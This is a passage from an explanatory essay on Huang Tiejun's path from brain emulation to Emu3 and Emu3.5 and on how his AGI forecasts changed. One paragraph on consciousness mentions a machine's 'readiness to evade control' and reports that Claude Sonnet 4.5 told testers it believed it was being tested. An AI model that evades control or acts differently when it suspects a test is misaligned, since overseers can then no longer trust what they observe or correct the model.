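| VBench (video generation) | 80.96 | Open-Sora 1.2 79.76; Kling 81.85; Gen-3 82.32 |

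BAAI emphasised that Emu3 beat SDXL, a popular open image generator, and LLaVA-1.6, an open model for answering questions about pictures. However, on the GenEval benchmark, another model expanded the short prompts into fuller descriptions for Emu3 but not for SDXL. Human judges who rated pictures for 100 prompts still put Emu3 ahead of SDXL and level with DALL-E 3. Emu3 led LLaVA-1.6 by only 0.4 points overall, helped by large leads in reading text and charts. It was ahead on four of the twelve tests and behind on the other eight.

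Huang described the results as "flagship-level performance", which is generous, since the best diffusion models were better at generating both images and video. The experiment still succeeded, because Emu3 showed that one fairly small Transformer could come close to several specialised systems at once, which had been far from obvious.

### What Emu3.5 added

A year later BAAI released a successor with 34.1 billion parameters, four times as many. The new model, described in *Emu3.5* (2025), learned mainly from video. BAAI collected 63 million videos with an average length of 6.5 minutes, nearly 800 years of footage. It kept about one frame every four seconds and interleaved the frames with transcripts of the speech, so the model often had to predict what a scene would look like a few seconds later. The model trained on more than 13 trillion tokens in total.

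Emu3.5 scored 0.86 on GenEval. It could also illustrate instructions step by step, show the views along a walk through an imagined place, and picture the stages of a robot's task. BAAI used ChatGPT to compare its output with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Emu3.5 won 65.5% of the comparisons on exploring places and 67.1% of those on robot tasks. But BAAI had trained it specifically on both kinds of task, and the robot test covered instructions and pictures rather than a real robot's movements.

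Huang said that with more parameters, data and computation, Emu3.5 had begun to understand and predict the dynamics of the physical world. Comparing it with Emu3 can't establish that greater scale was responsible, because Emu3.5 also had a better tokenizer and different data, and it started from Qwen3, an existing language model from Alibaba. BAAI's measurements during training are better evidence. Prediction errors kept falling on nine datasets held back from the model, some of them unlike its training data. This is encouraging because it shows that more video was still helping this one model, but establishing a scaling law would require comparing models of several sizes.

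BAAI also partly returned to diffusion. Because Emu3.5 produced tokens one at a time, it needed 512 seconds to make a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels. BAAI therefore adapted the trained model to start with a whole grid of noisy tokens and correct them together over several passes. This cut the time to 22 seconds with almost no loss of quality. BAAI also added optional diffusion models that turn the tokens into sharper pictures, and another that fills in continuous video between key frames.

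Emu3 had been promoted as needing no diffusion at all. Huang could fairly reply that the model still learned nearly everything through next-token prediction, since the adaptation took only a few billion tokens.

### The argument of 2026

In the interview Huang said that AI had found its path to AGI in 2018, when the first GPT combined the Transformer with next-token prediction. He reached this view in hindsight, since in 2019 he was still proposing the biological network as the blueprint. He now considers autoregression the only general route. He argued that if every kind of data needs its own architecture, the result isn't general intelligence.

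His explanation of why it works draws heavily on biology. Structure determines function, he said, and the Transformer is the structure. His brain-emulation papers start from the same premise, but it is weaker when applied to the Transformer. Copying the brain made sense because brains are known to think, whereas nobody knew beforehand that a Transformer would, and an untrained one can do nothing useful. Wang and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that conventional neural networks succeeded because they suit the way computers process signals and are easy to stack into very large models.

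In Huang's analogy, the data is the environment. Each prediction is an attempt, and each mistake changes the parameters, as pressure from the environment shapes a living thing. But an environment responds to what an animal does. BAAI's simulated worm changes what it senses by moving, whereas nothing Emu3.5 predicts in its main training can change the next frame of a recorded video. Emu3.5 later got feedback on its own output through reinforcement learning, but mostly from automatic scores for qualities such as attractiveness and legible text. Huang's neurocomputer was supposed to learn through a body in the world, which still seems the more natural way to find out what one's actions cause.

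Huang's main argument is that all intelligence uses the past to infer the future. An animal draws on experience to decide whether to flee, and people read books to judge better what will happen. This plausibly describes a large part of intelligence, but it leaves out what the prediction is for. An animal that foresees an attack will flee only if it also wants to survive.

Some of Huang's Chinese colleagues thought prediction from data missed something more basic. In 2018 Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese AI at Tsinghua University, argued that existing methods were flawed and that real AI would need understanding, a view that Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite. The 2024 review made the same criticism of newer systems, including ChatGPT, and added that deep learning was opaque and unsuitable for critical uses. Models have become far more capable since then, which answers much of the complaint about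 ability but not the one about opacity. Huang responded that demanding an explanation first is "a typical bookish mindset", and he returned to the example of the Wright brothers.

Predicting one token at a time also raises a technical worry. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that errors accumulate in long outputs because the model builds each new token on the ones it has already produced. Suppose that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that spoils everything after it. A picture of 4,096 tokens would then avoid such errors about 66% of the time, but a video of 131,072 tokens would avoid them only about twice in a million attempts. Real models do better, since many errors are harmless and a model can recover from others, but the problem still grows with length.

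### Diffusion and the limits of scaling

Huang accepts that diffusion is excellent for realistic pictures and video, but he objects that it concentrates on appearance and can't capture the relationships between things, above all in language. The VBench results give this view only mixed support. Of 14 video models, all but one of them diffusion models, Emu3 came second at placing objects correctly in relation to each other but eighth at including all the objects requested.

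Diffusion can also work on tokens instead of pixels. Emu3.5's faster method applies it to the same tokens the model had learned to predict, and lets all the tokens in a picture influence one another at once. The 2026 survey also describes NExT-OMNI, which replaces autoregression with discrete flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, for text, pictures, video and sound. That approach may not catch up with autoregression, but its existence makes it hard to argue that only one method can handle every kind of data.

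Huang rejected the view that larger models were reaching their limits, because he thought only language data had run out. He wants to add scientific measurements, down to the interactions of atoms and molecules, and argues that scaling will not end because the world is infinitely complex. Emu3.5's 800 years of video support his point about language data, since they show how much material remains outside text.

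The second part doesn't follow, because although an infinitely complex world always offers more to measure, someone has to pay for the measurements and for the computation to learn from them. The returns may also shrink. If a model's error fell with the tenth root of the amount of data, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. BAAI has met this kind of limit itself, when it used up the budget for its largest Aquila2 model long before it had exhausted the world's supply of text.

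Measurements, like any data, can be turned into tokens, but the conversion can also destroy the details that matter. BAAI tested how much of the writing in a picture was still readable after its new tokenizer had encoded and decoded it. At 512 × 512 pixels, about 72% of large text remained readable, but only 13% of small text did. The rival tokenizers in the test all did worse, though a tokenizer for scientific data could presumably be more precise.

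### What Huang gave up

Huang told The Intellectual that he had once believed people must understand the principles of intelligence before building it, but had since "liberated" himself from this belief. He had already rejected it in his 2017 paper, using the same airplane argument, so the remark is misleading if it describes a recent change of mind. He gave no date, and may have meant a time before 2017. The 2024 review, which he wrote with others, still supported the older view.

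After 2019, Huang gave up his original plan for building intelligence before understanding it. Emu3's design came from earlier language models rather than a map of the brain. It has no spiking neurons and runs on conventional chips rather than neuromorphic devices. Huang had once treated biological detail as the safest guide to intelligence and special hardware as the practical way to run it. By 2026 he regarded neither as necessary for AGI.

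Huang kept the last step of the plan, training, but recorded data largely replaced the body. He also kept his belief that engineers should get a machine working and leave the theory for later. That belief probably made the change easier, because he could drop the brain as a model without admitting that his method had been wrong. But the change also removed his original reason for confidence, which was that a sufficiently exact copy of a brain ought to think because the original does. The case for the Transformer rests entirely on what trained models turn out to be able to do.

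## Huang's forecasts, 2015–2026

Huang changed his route to AGI long before he changed his date for it. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he wrote in 2015 that he expected AGI around 2045, and in 2024, three years after WuDao, he still forecast about the same year. In early 2026, in the interview that Geopolitechs translated, he said that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent". A 2017 paper and the 2019 review by Huang and colleagues also put dates on the steps towards a neurocomputer.

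| Made in | Forecast | Route | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People will know in ten years whether machines can surpass them | Copying the brain, physically or in software, plus more data | 2025 | Largely right for intellectual tasks, though not by copying a brain |
| 2015 | AGI | Analogue hardware | About 2045 | Not yet due |
| 2017 | Imitation of the brain in "dozens of years" | Neurocomputer | No fixed year | Not yet due |
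| 2019 | A machine able to simulate a human brain in real time | BrainScaleS, a German neuromorphic computer | 2022 | Missed |
| 2019 | A detailed map of the human brain's neural network | Imaging and tracing | 2039 | Not yet due, and far behind |
| 2019 | A machine close to the brain in structure and far beyond it in performance | Neuromorphic devices | 2039 | Not yet due, and far behind |
| 2024 | AI that perceives the world as people do, can do anything they can, and is orders of magnitude faster | Not specified | 2044 | Not yet due; much closer for intellectual work than for manual work |
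| 2026 | AGI already exists "to a certain extent" | Next-token prediction with Transformers | Already | Depends on the definition |

Only two of the dated forecasts have reached their target dates. The one for 2025 held up well. In July of that year, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and AI has improved considerably since. Huang had listed several reasons for expecting machines to overtake people. The first was that engineers would reproduce the functions of the brain, but the one that turned out to matter most was the growth of data for machines to learn from.

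The forecast for 2022 was a German plan that Huang and his co-authors reported with approval. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, puts artificial neurons on whole silicon wafers and runs them 10,000 times faster than living ones. In 2016 it had 20 wafers with 4 million neurons. They wrote that a version with at least 500 wafers and 500 million neurons was expected by 2022, and that its speed would let it simulate a human brain in real time.

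This was optimistic even in theory. At the density of the 2016 machine, 500 wafers would hold 100 million neurons, not 500 million. Even with 500 million, each artificial neuron would have to simulate 200 real ones in turn, so the machine would have to save and reload every neuron's state and connection strengths at each step. The European project that paid for BrainScaleS ended in 2023 without building the 500-wafer machine.

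### Brain maps and brain-like machines

The two forecasts for 2039 are less firm in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text uses 有望 ("there is a good prospect of") for both the map and the machine, which the English abstract translates as "is expected to be realized" for the machine. The paper's conclusion also makes a weaker claim than its abstract, describing a machine that approaches or even surpasses a biological brain rather than one "far beyond the brain".

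"Performance" in these forecasts probably means speed more than intelligence. One of the review's examples is an artificial retina from Peking University that sends up to 40,000 pulses a second, while the cells of a primate's retina average a few dozen at most. If so, a faithful copy of a brain would outperform the original simply because electronics are faster than cells. Huang made the same distinction in 2024, when he expected AI to equal people in function and exceed them in speed.

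Emulating a brain requires mapping it first. Huang and colleagues supported their 20-year estimate with a target from a 2016 workshop of brain-research programmes, which was to analyse the brains of the fruit fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset (a small monkey) within ten years. That target fell due in 2026, so it is a useful early test of their estimate.

The forecast for the fruit fly was a clear success. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton University, published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. But the fast imaging that had encouraged Huang mattered less than he might have hoped. The three-day scan reported in 2019 used light microscopes, while FlyWire used much slower electron microscopy of another fly and then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the fibres.

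In 2025 researchers released a map of a week-old zebrafish larva's brain, but it still needed a lot of correction. A map of the mouse's brain was much further off. The American intelligence programme that had begun work on a cubic millimetre of cortex in 2016 published its results in April 2025. The tissue, from a mouse's visual cortex, contained about 200,000 cells, including some 84,000 neurons, and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, and anyone building an emulation would need this kind of information about what each neuron does. But a cubic millimetre is only about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, and the team had fully checked only a small fraction of the fibres. The marmoset's brain is more than ten times the size of the mouse's.

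A human brain has a volume of around 1.2 million cubic millimetres. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of a patient's temporal cortex, and the images alone filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would fill about 1.7 million petabytes.

Huang's date also requires a daunting pace. Biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, in 1986. Getting from there to the fly took 38 years, so the size of the largest complete map doubled about every four years. To reach the 10^11 neurons of a person by 2039, it would have to double about every nine months. At FlyWire's rate of checking, the work would take more than 20 million person-years. Better software could cut that enormously, and 13 of the 20 years remain. But the forecast now depends on AI making brain mapping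 far less laborious, which would mean that advanced AI had arrived before the map.

Hardware has advanced faster than brain mapping. The 2019 review describes Zhejiang University's first Darwin chip. In August 2025 the university announced a computer called Darwin Monkey, with about 2 billion artificial neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. That is 2% of a human brain's neurons and 0.1% of its synapses. If the number of synapses doubled every 16 months, a machine could have as many as the brain by 2039, but its builders would still not know how to connect its neurons.

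### What Huang has meant by AGI

In 2017 Huang counted self-awareness as part of AGI, but in the 2026 interview he set this requirement aside. He believes AGI already exists if the term means a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks as people do. He said that AGI with self-awareness "has not yet been achieved, or at least it remains an open question".

Huang presented the stricter definition as the original one, saying that the people who coined "artificial general intelligence" in the 1990s assumed AI would need self-awareness. But the American physicist Mark Gubrud, who made the earliest known use of the term in 1997, specified that such systems did not have to be conscious. The self-awareness requirement came from Huang or the researchers he had been reading, and he was free to drop it.

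What Huang meant by consciousness had also never been very clear. In a 2021 safety paper, he and his co-authors say that AGI should develop a consciousness like that of people, but they also list uncontrollable consciousness as a danger. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds two meanings of the word. In one place it seems to mean the ability to learn how to learn, and in another a machine's awareness of its situation and readiness to evade control. Today's models have some of both. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. If Huang meant subjective experience, though, it might never be possible to score his forecast of AGI in the strict sense, because there is no agreed test for such experience.

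For the looser sense, he offered the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He said large models had reached this level, and the evidence supports him. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text chats with a person and a model at the same time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a certain kind of character. But five minutes of chat is a poor measure of whether a system can do the work people do, and Huang said any finite measurement gives only "a small window" into intelligence.

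Huang used a higher standard later in the same interview. Discussing models of the physical world, he said that the language and images on the internet are "not enough to support true general intelligence" (Geopolitechs' translation). The models he credits with AGI learned mostly from such data. He may have meant that AGI comes in degrees, which would fit his phrase "to a certain extent", but he didn't say how much was still missing.

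### Why 2045 became "already"

Giving up self-awareness can't fully explain the change, because Huang's 2024 forecast was already about what AI would be able to perceive and do. Between 2024 and 2026, he relaxed the breadth of ability he required. In 2024 he forecast AI that could do *anything* people can, while in 2026 he described AI that can do *a wide variety* of things. A model that writes software and explains novels but can't repair a roof would fit the 2026 description but not the 2024 forecast, so Huang could consistently believe both that AGI exists and that his 2024 forecast will come true on time.

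Large models had also improved greatly since 2024, above all in mathematics and programming, after OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. That would be a good reason to bring a forecast forward, but the evidence Huang gave in 2026 was mostly of a kind he had accepted before. He said that current models are stronger than many people and often understand a long novel more thoroughly than most readers. In 2023 he had already pointed out that language models have more general knowledge than any individual and that machines have sensors more precise than human senses, yet in 2024 he still thought AI needed another 20 years.

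Emu3 and its successor gave him newer evidence, since they dealt with perception, which the 2024 forecast had singled out. But they showed only that one model could handle pictures and video about as well as specialised systems, and CALVIN, the robot test he cited, takes place in a simulation. They are much stronger evidence for his belief that one method can cover many kinds of data than for the claim that AGI has arrived.

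Huang's switch to large models barely changed his forecast, even though they don't need the brain maps and devices that a neurocomputer required, which were decades away. In 2015 his date was 30 years off, or about 2045. In 2024 it was 20 years off, or about 2044, so the estimate had shortened by a year at most, which is no more than rounding. The 2019 forecast doesn't show a shortening either. It put the brain-like machine at about 2039, five years before the date he gave in 2024, but the two dates aren't comparable because that machine was only the physical platform for AGI and its builders would still have had to train it.

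Huang seems to have adopted large models in 2021 without thinking they were enough. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown University study, describes three paths to AGI that he named, but gives no dates for them. The paths were "information models" built with big data and a lot of computation, embodied models trained by reinforcement learning, and brain emulation. Huang expected scaling to keep working, but he described language models as "static emergence based on big data" and said that AI also had to take in information from several senses in real time. At the time, he thought AGI depended on combining all three approaches.

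If AGI needs all three, it can't arrive before the slowest of them, which for Huang was brain emulation. This would explain why WuDao didn't change his forecast date. Tang Jie, who had led WuDao, China's largest model at the time, was also unconvinced that large models would be sufficient. Hannas and colleagues report that Tang thought scaling had a long way to go but could not guarantee AGI, and that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world".

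By 2026 Huang considered next-token prediction the only general route, so he no longer had to wait for the brain maps. That removed the reason for a date in the 2040s, and his looser definition allowed him to say that AGI had already arrived. The weak point of this explanation is that Huang has not given it himself. In the interview he neither mentioned 2045 nor said when AI would be able to do everything people can. The only span of years he gave for the future was in a warning that researchers might not build AI "even in 300 years" if they insisted on understanding everything in theory first.
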